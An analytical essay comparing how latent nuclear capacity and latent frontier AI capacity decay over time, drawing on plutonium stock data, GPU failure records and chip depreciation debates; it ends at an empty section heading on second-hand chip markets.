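# Why latent frontier AI capacity may decay faster than latent nuclear capacity

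## What latent capacity means for nuclear weapons and for AI

Latent capacity is the unused ability to produce a weapon or other strategic technology fairly quickly. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons. A country with a large civil nuclear industry has much of what a bomb programme would need, and several countries have stayed at that point for decades. Japan, the usual example, has no nuclear weapons and has agreed by treaty not to build any, but analysts generally think it could produce one within a couple of years of deciding to, and perhaps within months.

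A government might forgo frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, because it thinks them too dangerous or has signed an agreement to stop. It might still want to keep the option of building them later, as Japan seems to have done with nuclear weapons. The worry is that an AI option could lose its value as the technology ages. Plutonium stored today will serve much the same purpose in twenty years, while newer chips and models soon overtake any given year's best. How much this matters depends on what the government wants the option for.

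### Latency, hedging and the recessed deterrent

Scholars define nuclear latency differently. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, define it broadly, as the capacity to build nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, prefer a test that an outsider can check, counting a state as latent if it has a working plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. Either kind of plant can produce the fissile material for a bomb's core. By that test, 32 states have been latent at some time. Ten of them have or once had nuclear weapons, another seventeen had a weapons programme, and the other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one.

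Sources disagree on whether latency implies intent. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, counts a state as latent if it has the capability, with or without intent. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve the word for capability that accumulates unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes. Eisenstadt's usage is easier to apply to AI. A data centre that a company built to sell cloud services contains the same machines whatever the government intends to do with them, and analysts should be able to describe what a country can do without first establishing its government's motives.

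In *Never Say Never Again*, a winter 2002–03 article, Levite tried to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. Part of his answer was that many governments had neither pursued the bomb to the end nor renounced it. He called this nuclear hedging and placed it between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback. Eisenstadt summarizes hedging as latency plus intent, and adds that a state may hedge merely by appearing to keep a viable option.

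The recessed deterrent is an Indian idea. In April 1998, a month before India's nuclear tests, Air Commodore Jasjit Singh, who directed the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, described it in *The challenges of strategic defence* (1998), an article for the magazine Frontline. India would keep warheads, delivery systems and infrastructure undeployed but ready to deploy quickly, and it would tell its adversaries so. Singh thought India already had most of the material it needed. He cited estimates that it would have more than 250 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 2000, enough for about fifty bombs. Missiles were the weak point, with an operational force perhaps ten years away.

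Later writers have used the term for something closer to a working arsenal. Ghoshal (2016), in *India's Recessed Deterrence Posture*, applies it to warheads kept apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Japan is much further from a bomb, with no known warhead programme and no announced timetable for one. The part of Singh's proposal that applies to AI is the element of policy. In this wider sense, recessed capacity is latent capacity that a state deliberately holds back as a form of restraint.

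Breakout time is the time from the decision to use latent capacity to the finished weapon or system. Nuclear analysts often use the term more narrowly. Eisenstadt counts only the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one device at its declared plants, and notes that turning the material into a weapon takes longer. Levite and Dalton say analysts focus on fissile material because it is the bottleneck that outsiders can most easily observe and count, and because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has a mandate to monitor only that. They also warn that this focus is misleading, since a state may have the material but lack a usable warhead. Insiders misjudge the work too. Iraqi scientists, for example, promised Saddam Hussein a pace that was not technically feasible.

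Estimates of Japan's breakout time vary accordingly. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated under a year in 1999, and Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, reports that some analysts estimate two years and others less than six months. Levite and Dalton estimate months. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with their own scale of nuclear status, on which merely latent states are more than two years from a weapon and only states that deliberately seek the option come within six months. Japan has a short breakout time without clear evidence of intent, so the two need to be measured separately.

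### Japan's position

Japan signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970, and IAEA inspectors check its nuclear plants. Since 1967 its governments have also professed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to produce them and not to allow them into the country. Over the same period Japan has built up a civil fuel cycle, including reprocessing, and a large stock of plutonium that has been separated from spent fuel but not yet reused in a reactor. The Carnegie Endowment counted six states with civil reprocessing programmes, and Japan was the only one without nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether anyone planned the resulting option to build weapons. Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, call it a "long-practiced nuclear hedge". Kitamura (1996) describes the plutonium programme as a logical extension of an energy policy that aimed at independence. The Belfer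 Center's *Nuclear Policy Gridlock in Japan* points to a third possibility, which is that both the fuel cycle and the abstention from weapons have persisted because political leaders, ministries, private companies and prefectural governors can each block a major change. On that account, an option can last half a century without anyone planning it. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans for a bomb. The policy is now under review. Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), which relays Japanese press coverage from November, reports that the government is leaning towards keeping the three principles but allowing nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. That exception would not change the ban on Japanese production.

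### The ingredients of each capacity

Levite and Dalton list five requirements for a state at the nuclear threshold: fissile material, the expertise to make a weapon from it, delivery vehicles, armed forces able to deploy and control the weapon, and a policy for holding back and for going ahead. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) base their idea of a European "AI latency" on Japan, and list existing models, shared computing resources, datasets, skilled people and an agreed trigger for action. A fuller list must also include the factories that make the computers and the power stations that run them.

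| Part of the capacity | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
| Plants that make more of it | Reprocessing and enrichment plants | Chip factories and their equipment suppliers |
| Supporting infrastructure | Reactors and the rest of the fuel cycle | Data centres and electricity |
| Methods | Weapons expertise | Training methods and datasets |
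| Finished product | An assembled weapon, which a latent state lacks | Model weights, which a latent state may keep |
| Skilled people | Nuclear scientists and engineers | People who train, adapt and run models |
| Means of use | Delivery systems, command and control | Computers that run the model for its users |

The comparison between nuclear and AI capacity fits worst for model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download this file. A state that has stored a finished bomb is nuclear-armed, whatever it calls itself, but hardly anyone would call a state a frontier AI power because it has stored the weights of a retired model, even though those weights are also a finished product. A state with only latent AI capacity can therefore start from a complete, working system, which no state with only latent nuclear capacity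 has.

A stock of plutonium also stays useful for longer than a stock of AI chips. Once a country has enough plutonium for the few bombs it might want, it could close its reprocessing plant and still have the plutonium. AI chips supply compute, the computing capacity for both training (producing a model) and inference (running the finished model for users), and a state that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying or making newer ones. If a country without its own chip factories later decides to develop frontier AI, it will depend on foreign sellers being willing to supply it at that time. A country that has already stored the plutonium it needs for weapons is less dependent on foreign suppliers, though it may still need parts and equipment from abroad.

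### Two yardsticks

Capacity can mean the ability to meet a fixed target or the ability to match the current best. For AI, these two definitions give such different results that a statement such as "the country could rebuild its AI capability in a year" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the target.

The target for latent nuclear capacity is fixed, because a bomb of 1945 design, though small by present standards, would still destroy much of a city. Fuhrmann gives estimates from a simulator by the historian Alex Wellerstein. A 15-kiloton bomb, the size of the one the United States dropped on Hiroshima, would kill about 83,800 people if it exploded above Houston. The largest bomb in the current American arsenal has eighty times the yield but would kill about 355,890, a little over four times as many. Singh based his case for a modest posture on the same fact. He argued that deterrence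 does not require an arsenal equal to the adversary's. He took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as proof, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union but still settled by negotiation because a few Soviet weapons would have reached American cities.

OpenAI's o1 is an example of how the frontier moves. It was among the strongest AI models on the market in December 2024. Its weights, run on suitable chips, would produce output of the same quality today, and it could still be used to summarise documents or draft routine code. But newer models have surpassed it, so a state that had kept only o1 and the means to build a similar model would no longer have a frontier capability.

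The moving frontier also changes what breakout time means for AI. Suppose a state needs eighteen months to train a model as good as the best one available on the day it decides. If its rivals keep working, it will finish eighteen months behind them, whereas a bomb programme of the same length would still give it a bomb. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as researchers find better methods. A state that can learn those methods may find a fixed AI target easier to reach over the years, even with its old chips, while falling further behind the frontier.

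The standard a nuclear explosive must meet is about as fixed as any in military technology. Delivery requirements are less fixed, because whether a warhead reaches its target depends on the other side's defences. Singh, for example, wanted missiles because interceptors might stop aircraft.

### Wear and obsolescence

A latent capacity can lose value through wear or obsolescence. Wear occurs when things physically fail or change, as when a chip burns out, a reprocessing plant corrodes, or an engineer retires without having trained a successor. Obsolescence occurs when something better appears, which makes the old thing less valuable by comparison even if it still works.

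Separated plutonium loses value almost entirely through wear. Its composition changes slowly through radioactive decay, and no one is going to develop a better plutonium that makes existing stocks obsolete. Model weights do not degrade if they are copied and stored with ordinary care, but they can fall behind the frontier within months. Chips and people are subject to both wear and obsolescence. An AI researcher who leaves the field for five years forgets some of what they knew, and some of what they remember is no longer used.

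Spare parts, maintenance and training can hold off wear at a roughly predictable cost, but they do not prevent obsolescence. The only remedy for obsolescence is to acquire the newer technology, which may be what a state that has forgone frontier AI promised not to do.

### Which yardstick for which purpose

A government that mainly wants security of supply can use the fixed standard. Ward-Jackson and McBride call for a "good enough" model for this purpose, which Europe could put together if foreign suppliers cut off access. An ageing model on working chips may be enough to keep ministries and hospitals running, and the main danger is that the chips wear out. But the standard probably rises gradually as offices come to depend on better models, and some uses never had a fixed standard, such as defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest AI.

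If the goal is parity with rivals, latent AI capacity has to be measured against the frontier, and the Japanese precedent is weakest for this goal. Fuhrmann describes a form of latent deterrence that he calls delayed attack, in which a state threatens to build a bomb after a war has begun and then use it. The reply could come months or even a few years late and be just as terrible. Delay hurts an AI latecomer much more if its rival has kept improving in the meantime. The comparison would be stronger if some level of AI capability were enough regardless of what the other side had, as Singh believed a small nuclear arsenal was. Nobody has yet identified such a level for military or economic competition.

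If states agreed to limit AI capability and kept to the limit, the frontier would stand still, and old chips would lose value mainly by wearing out. The ability to exceed the limit would then be capacity against a fixed standard, much like the ability to build a first bomb. But a breach would start a race, and relative position would matter again. Fuhrmann's history includes threats to match a rival. In 1961, for example, Gamal Abdel Nasser declared that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. A comparable threat to resume frontier AI development would be credible only if the state making it still had the chips and people to keep up with whoever broke the agreement first.

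## Physical measurements: how plutonium and AI chips age

Physicists know plutonium's decay rate to several significant figures. Annual failure rates for AI chips, calculated from published records, range from under 1% to about 9%. Those records cover machines that were running, with engineers available to repair them. Both sets of measurements cover only wear, not obsolescence.

### Japan's plutonium and the americium in it

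Plutonium from power reactors is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and some decay much faster than others. Plutonium-239, the main ingredient of a weapon, has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so a store of it loses about 0.003% a year. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.3 years and loses 4.7% a year. It decays into americium-241, which accumulates because its own half-life is about 432 years. In a sealed store, the amount of americium rises for about seventy years after reprocessing.

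Americium makes old plutonium harder to handle. Plutonium-239 gives off mostly alpha particles, which a rubber glove stops. Americium-241 also emits gamma rays, some of which pass through the gloves and thin panels of an ordinary glovebox, so workers need more shielding, shorter shifts or remote equipment. Chemists can remove the americium, which makes the plutonium nearly as easy to handle as when it was new, but they need a working plant to do it. A state that turned to a thirty-year-old stock might have to include that step in its breakout time.

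Japan's published data show how little plutonium a stockpile loses. According to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), the country owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025: 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. Japan recovered no plutonium from spent fuel that year and used none in its reactors. The domestic stock grew from 8.6 tonnes because 1.3 tonnes came back from France as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, for the Takahama power station. The industry association JAIF adds that British and French plants recovered no plutonium for Japan that year either.

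The British part of the stock is the best place to see decay, since apparently nothing entered or left it. It fell from 21,713 to 21,693 kg, or by 0.09%. The previous year's drop was similar, from 21,735 kg, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024*. The fissile part fell from 14,437 to 14,416 kg in 2025, or by 0.15%. Fissile isotopes are those that slow neutrons can split, and the Cabinet Office counts plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 under that heading. Plutonium-241 does nearly all the decaying, so the loss falls on the fissile part. (The fissile part seems to have lost a kilogram more than the whole, presumably through rounding.)

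If plutonium-241 decays at 4.7% a year and the year's loss was 20 kg, the British store held about 420 kg of it, or 2% of the total. Over the next twenty years, about 250 kg of that will turn into americium, shrinking the plutonium stock by a little over 1%. Once nearly all the plutonium-241 has decayed, the stock will have lost only about 2% of its weight and 3% of its fissile content.

Inside Japan, the loss to decay is smaller than the uncertainty in the accounts. For the reprocessing sites, the Cabinet Office recorded 0.5 kg of plutonium lost to decay in 2025 and 3.2 kg of "material unaccounted for", which is the gap between the books and the physical inventory. This gap can arise from measurement errors or from powder sticking to equipment.

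A weapons planner would worry more about where the plutonium is and what form it is in than about its age. The 9.9 tonnes on Japanese soil would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs, using the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kg each. But most of it is mixed-oxide powder or finished fuel, so weapon builders would first have to separate the plutonium from the uranium and turn it into metal. Only two thirds of the plutonium is fissile, whereas weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90% plutonium-239. The other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons that complicate bomb design. These obstacles exist from the start and change little as the stock ages.

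### Plutonium inside weapons

A finished weapon is more sensitive to age than a can of powder, because its plutonium core, called the pit, has to implode precisely. When a plutonium-239 atom decays, it emits an alpha particle, which becomes a helium atom trapped in the metal. The uranium nucleus left behind recoils and knocks many nearby atoms out of place. American weapons scientists worried that decades of this damage might change the metal enough to spoil the implosion.

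The United States stopped making pits in quantity in 1989 and stopped explosive testing in 1992, so its laboratories had to estimate pit lifetimes indirectly. Los Alamos and Livermore combined records of underground tests with laboratory experiments and computer simulations. JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed this work in 2006. It concluded that most types of primary, the first stage of a weapon, had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" and that the laboratories had clear remedies for the rest.

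Livermore researchers also sped up aging by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239. Their December 2012 article, "Plutonium at 150 years: Going Strong and Aging Gracefully", appears in *Plutonium Pits*, the Los Alamos Study Group's list of documents on the subject. The method's weakness is that radiation damage builds up faster, but the slow processes that repair the metal do not speed up to match.

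Officials were more cautious than the scientists. In a 2008 memo quoted in Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, the secretaries of energy and defense put the minimum life of a pit at 85 to 100 years, depending on the warhead, and wrote that ageing still made overall performance uncertain. Congress later asked for a new review, which the JASON panel split into two phases, according to its short letter report *Pit Aging* (2019). The covering letter, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), said that current assessments showed no "impending issues for the stockpile". But the panel also urged the government to resume making pits as soon as it could, and called for more research into how long plutonium takes to degrade unacceptably. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland inferred in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves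 to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* that nobody had established that timescale, even after all the earlier work.

The latest review, by JASON (2026), defines a pit's lifetime as the time until ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a weapon's performance, so each type of weapon has its own figure. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* gives the main finding in its headline and suggests that this finding weakens the case for large-scale production. Nuclear Watch New Mexico opposes the new pit factories. Its *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* reports little or no change since 2006 and puts the average age of existing pits at around 43 years. The group acknowledges that the panel still recommends a production capability as insurance.

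This argument matters very little for a latent nuclear power, though it matters a great deal for American budgets. Published official estimates of pit life start at 85 years, and a country in Japan's position has no pits to age and would cast new ones from its stored material. It also has none of a warhead's other perishable parts. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, listed some of them in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006): high explosives and other organic components that age, and metal parts that corrode.

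Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is the one nuclear ingredient that decays quickly. Its half-life is about 12.3 years, so a store loses 5.5% a year and about two thirds in twenty years. Modern warheads use a few grams of it to boost the fission explosion, and nuclear-armed states have to replenish it regularly. A bomb of 1945 design needs no tritium, so a state that wanted only one simple bomb could ignore it. A state that wanted compact, boosted warheads for missiles would need either a steady supply of tritium or a reactor that could make it after the decision to build them.

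### The Titan record

The lifespan of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, depends on its temperature, its workload and how well the chip and its board were made, so GPUs have no half-life. One of the longest detailed records comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs installed.

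*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016, including replacements. For 3,093 of them the first failure was a memory error, and for 1,127 it was a lost connection to the host processor. The remaining 15,099 (78%) had no recorded failure. This is not a seven-year survival rate, because some GPUs were in the machine for only part of that time, and the full lifespan of those still working when they were removed, or when Titan closed, is unknown.

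Failures per year of operation are a fairer measure. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU running time. Dividing the 4,220 failures by that figure gives a rate of about 4% a year. The rate is approximate because the running time includes GPUs installed from 2016 onwards, few of which failed.

Lost connections and the first of two waves of memory errors both peaked after about three and a half years of service. Both kinds of error were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit board, so the peak may reflect one bad component more than how GPUs age in general. Engineers reworked the mechanical assembly of Titan's GPUs twice and their circuit boards once, and the full record covers more than 30,000 GPUs for 18,688 positions. A state without access to the manufacturer could not have maintained Titan this way.

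Cooling made a large difference too. The cooling unit sat at the bottom of each cabinet, and in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, Clark, Min and colleagues (2025) expected the GPUs at the top to fail sooner because they ran hotter. Min, Wang and Chen (2026) reanalysed the same 19,319 units in *SSH-Net* and found the highest risk in the top third of the cabinet and the lowest in the bottom third. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the Oak Ridge survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom third survived three years. After six years, the survival rate was still above 90% for the best-placed GPUs but closer to 60% for the worst-placed.

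### Failures in AI clusters

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives a much shorter, widely repeated lifetime of one to three years under heavy use. Goedecke traced that figure to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview. The article also includes a better-supported estimate, based on Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days of training, Meta counted 148 interruptions from GPU faults and 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory. Tom's Hardware calculated that about 9% of the chips would fail each year at that rate.

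The calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip, but many interruptions leave the chip working. *Leto* (2026), a study of recovery methods, separates faults that need a hardware reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same machines. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. The gap is probably due to differences in clusters and definitions, but either figure means 9% overestimates permanent losses among fairly new chips.

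In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs over 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, an academic supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Machines with A100s were available 99.4% of the time and machines with the newer H100s 99.3%, which means nine or ten minutes of downtime a day. Each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100. The researchers suspect this is mainly because the H100 has more than twice as much memory. The H100's other critical components were more reliable than the A100's. The H100 data cover only 146 days, which is too short to reveal much about ageing.

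*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, estimates that operators need 5 to 20% spare capacity. The researchers simulated a month-long training job on 800 GPUs. The job needed 160 spare GPUs, or 20%, if recovery from a failure took 40 minutes, but only 5% if it took five minutes. The final paper gives only the lower figure. These spares replace GPUs that are out of action for minutes or hours, so the estimate doesn't show how many chips a country would lose permanently. Permanent losses on Delta seem to have been few and early. Most of the serious memory errors occurred on six of 848 GPUs while staff were still testing the system, and staff probably replaced those six.

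In frontier-scale training, short interruptions can waste much of the available computing time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, or roughly one per server every fourteen months. Hardware caused 78% of them, and GPU memory was the largest single source. Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With the usual method, each failure stops every GPU for about ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. Their new method keeps unaffected groups of GPUs running and raises that share to 80%.

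For a state with an ageing reserve, this effect could matter more than the number of dead chips. If the failure rate doubled as the hardware aged, the state might still have most of its GPUs but barely be able to carry out a large training run. Engineers can install better recovery software on old machines, which would offset some of the damage.

The most pessimistic figure comes from IBM, which had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The rate seems likely to refer to whole servers, in which case it includes failures of power supplies, network cards and other parts as well as GPUs. Even so, it would be a serious problem for a country that could no longer get repairs from its vendors.

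### Old chips, stored chips and the parts around them

One recent experiment comes close to the conditions an isolated state would face. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a model Nvidia had released about six years before the team bought them, and ran it for a year without manufacturer support. They recorded 58 incidents. Resets and restarts cleared 50, and the other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Losing one GPU in 128 is an annual loss of 0.8%. The team had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected weak ones, so the figure applies only to screened GPUs, but a government stocking a reserve could screen its GPUs in the same way.

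Cao and colleagues used their cluster only to run finished models, and they advise against training on such hardware. The links between V100s carry a third as much data per second as those between H100s, and one failed device can set a weeks-long training run back to its last checkpoint. A reserve of old chips is therefore more dependable for running existing models than for training a new frontier model.

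All these records come from machines in use, but a state holding AI capacity in reserve might keep some of its chips in storage. Much of the wear in a running chip comes from heat, electric current and repeated warming and cooling, which stop when the power is off. But moisture still seeps into packaging, contacts corrode, seals and some capacitors dry out, and flash memory gradually loses its charge. Fewer chips should fail each year in cool, dry storage than in constant use, but this is an inference from how chips fail, not a measured rate. Faults that developed in storage might go unnoticed until someone switched the machines on. The owner could check for them by starting up a sample every year.

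Age may matter more later in a chip's life. Reliability engineers often describe hardware failures with a "bathtub" curve, in which failures are common in new equipment, rare in middle life and common again near the end. Testing before storage removes most of the early failures. Late failures hardly appear in the data because Titan closed after seven years and the second-hand V100s were probably no more than eight years old.

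The parts around the GPU may fail first, as they did in seven of the eight replacements that Cao and colleagues made. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, does not wear out, but it can contain faults that only the manufacturer can fix. On Meta's cluster, a firmware bug locked storage drives into read-only mode. On Delta, firmware bugs may also have caused some failures of a control processor inside the GPU, and clearing those failures took a reset or a reboot. A state that lost access to updates could tolerate known bugs on a system it never changed, but it would have more trouble if it had to combine old and new machines quickly.

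### How much of the gap is physical

The table compares the measured rates, assuming each chip rate stays constant over time. The last three columns show the percentage that would still be working, or undecayed.

| Material or equipment | Annual loss | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (Japan's stock in Britain) | 0.09%, slowly falling | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
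| GPUs, at the rate in *DumpsterCluster* | 0.8% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| GPUs, at Titan's average rate | 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| Tritium | 5.5% | 75% | 57% | 32% |
| GPUs, at the rate from Tom's Hardware | 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

The twenty-year figures for GPUs extend far beyond any of the records. They are probably too favourable for their assumed failure rates, since failures tend to become more common as GPUs age.

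At Titan's rate, chips wear out more than forty times as fast as plutonium decays. A government could still cover the loss by buying extra chips. To have 10,000 working GPUs in ten years, it would need about 15,000 today at Titan's rate, or 26,000 at the rate from Tom's Hardware. That is expensive, but it is an ordinary stock-control problem, much like the one nuclear-armed states already manage with tritium.

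Wear is too slow to explain why an AI reserve might lose most of its value within a few years. Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that better chips are a bigger cause. To run a model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), their V100s needed about forty times as much electricity per unit of output as Nvidia's B200, a chip three generations newer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they needed about four times as much. The two chips came out roughly seven years apart. Over seven years, wear at Titan's rate would remove a quarter of a stock of V100s, or 0.4 of a halving, compared with between two and five halvings from better chips. By this rough measure, wear makes up between a fourteenth and a sixth of the total decline. The share would be larger at higher failure rates, reaching about a third in the worst case here, and smaller if the comparison also included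 progress in the models themselves. For a government that just wants to keep one frozen model running, only wear matters, since a V100 needs no more electricity for that job than it did when it was new.

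## Prices, accounts and usage records: how soon AI chips become outdated

Oak Ridge closed Titan in 2019, when most of its GPUs still worked. As Goedecke points out, the laboratory could have kept Titan running, but it got more for its money and maintenance effort from Summit, the newer supercomputer that replaced it. AI companies make the same choice when they replace working chips. Their accounts, rental prices and training records give some idea of how quickly chips become outdated.

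A chip has three lifetimes of different lengths in these records. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase cost. Its frontier training life starts at its release and ends with the last frontier model trained on it. Its commercial life ends when no customer will pay enough to cover the cost of running it. People who say that AI chips last "a few years" often don't specify which lifetime they mean.

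### Why scarce power retires working chips

An owner with electricity to spare should keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. If the site has no spare electricity, though, every old chip takes up power that a newer one could use. By Goedecke's rough figures, an Nvidia B100, announced in 2024, draws about twice as much power as an Nvidia A100 from 2020 but does about five times as much work. A data centre with enough power for 10,000 A100s could instead run 5,000 B100s, which would do two and a half times as much work. The A100s may still be profitable, but by keeping them the owner gives up 60% of the work the site could do.

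Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), went further in *AI Chip Lifespans* in December 2025. He argued that an old chip is not worth running once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. He cited an index from the data firm Silicon Data that rates Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, as roughly 25 times more efficient.

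The H100 was still a long way from that point. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. If cooling adds a third and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, each GPU costs about 17 cents an hour to power. Kshirsagar quoted a rent of $2.10 an hour. Staff, buildings and networks cost money too, but the electricity price would have had to rise about twelvefold for power alone to cost as much as the rent.

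Scarce power gives an isolated state less reason to scrap old chips than it gives a state that can buy new ones. In the example, the owner replaces its A100s only because it can buy B100s. A state that cannot buy B100s gains nothing by switching off its A100s, but it would struggle to match a rival that had B100s. To do the work of 100,000 B100s, it would need 500,000 A100s and two and a half times as much electricity.

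### How long developers train frontier models on a chip

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, has measured how long chip designs stay in use for frontier training, from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It combined its database of AI models, which lists their publication dates, training compute and chips, with its database of chips and their release dates. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. After excluding consumer graphics cards, Epoch had 149 frontier models trained on 14 chip designs.

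Epoch could not yet measure the frontier life of designs that were still in use, so it left out any that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months. Among chips at least as new as Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were seven months or less, so a longer gap probably means that developers have moved on. Of the twelve designs that remained, the five dating from the V100 onwards had a median frontier life of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but they are a poorer guide to the present because they had trained an average of about two frontier models each, compared with about nine for the newer designs.

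Leaving out the two designs still in use probably makes frontier lives look a little too short, since long-lived designs are more likely to be in use at any given time. But even if both lasted longer than 3.9 years, the median for all seven recent designs would be no more than 4.5 years. Two other features of the data matter less. Developers publish models weeks or months after they finish training them, which lengthens the figures slightly, and Epoch could not identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models, though it thinks only nine of those could affect the result. The sample is also small, with only five designs.

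Epoch measures a chip's frontier life from its release, but a government might buy the chip much later. A state that stocked up on a typical design eighteen months after its release could expect about 2.4 years of frontier use from it. How long a chip stays in frontier use also depends on what else developers can buy. They switch to newer chips because those are faster and cheaper to use. A developer who couldn't get newer chips could keep training on the old ones, but it would take more time and power. When Epoch widened its study from frontier models to all notable models, it found developers still training on one design 6.5 years after its release.

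### The depreciation dispute

Companies charge the cost of a chip against profit over its expected useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts, a method called straight-line depreciation. Kshirsagar's earlier post, *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts the price of an H100 at roughly $30,000, which is $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three. The company spends the same cash either way, but assuming the longer life makes its profits look higher in the early years.

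In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) describes this as a break from 2020–2024, when many large technology companies steadily lengthened their estimates. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, brought the dispute to the general press in November 2025. He argued that AI hardware lasts two to three years, and that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the equipment over four to six years, based on how long it actually lasts and how heavily they use it.

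The charge of fraud is hard to sustain. According to National Law Review, US accounting rules define useful life as each company's own estimate of how long it will use the equipment. Two companies with similar machines can properly reach different estimates because their workloads, cooling and buildings differ, and a company that changes its estimate is not admitting an error. A six-year accounting life is also weak evidence that a chip stays useful for six years, because it is a forecast by a company with a financial interest in the estimate, though auditors must be able to check the reasons for it.

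Resale prices offer a partial test of these assumed lives. National Law Review cites a Wall Street Journal report that three-year-old H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones. After three years, straight-line depreciation leaves 50% of the purchase price if the assumed life is six years, 40% if it is five and nothing if it is three. A resale price somewhat below half would therefore fit Amazon's five years better than Burry's two or three. It would also fit a schedule that charges more depreciation in the early years, which the rules allow.

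Kshirsagar agreed with Burry about how long a chip lasts. In an earlier post he estimated one to three years, relying partly on the unnamed Google architect, but failure records from Titan and newer clusters do not support the architect's estimate. His economic argument is stronger. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100, so a company with three-year-old chips may be unable to compete with one that has the latest. He contrasted this with the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, when bankrupt companies' optical fibre sold cheaply and remained usable for decades.

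### The second-hand market and the recovery in rents

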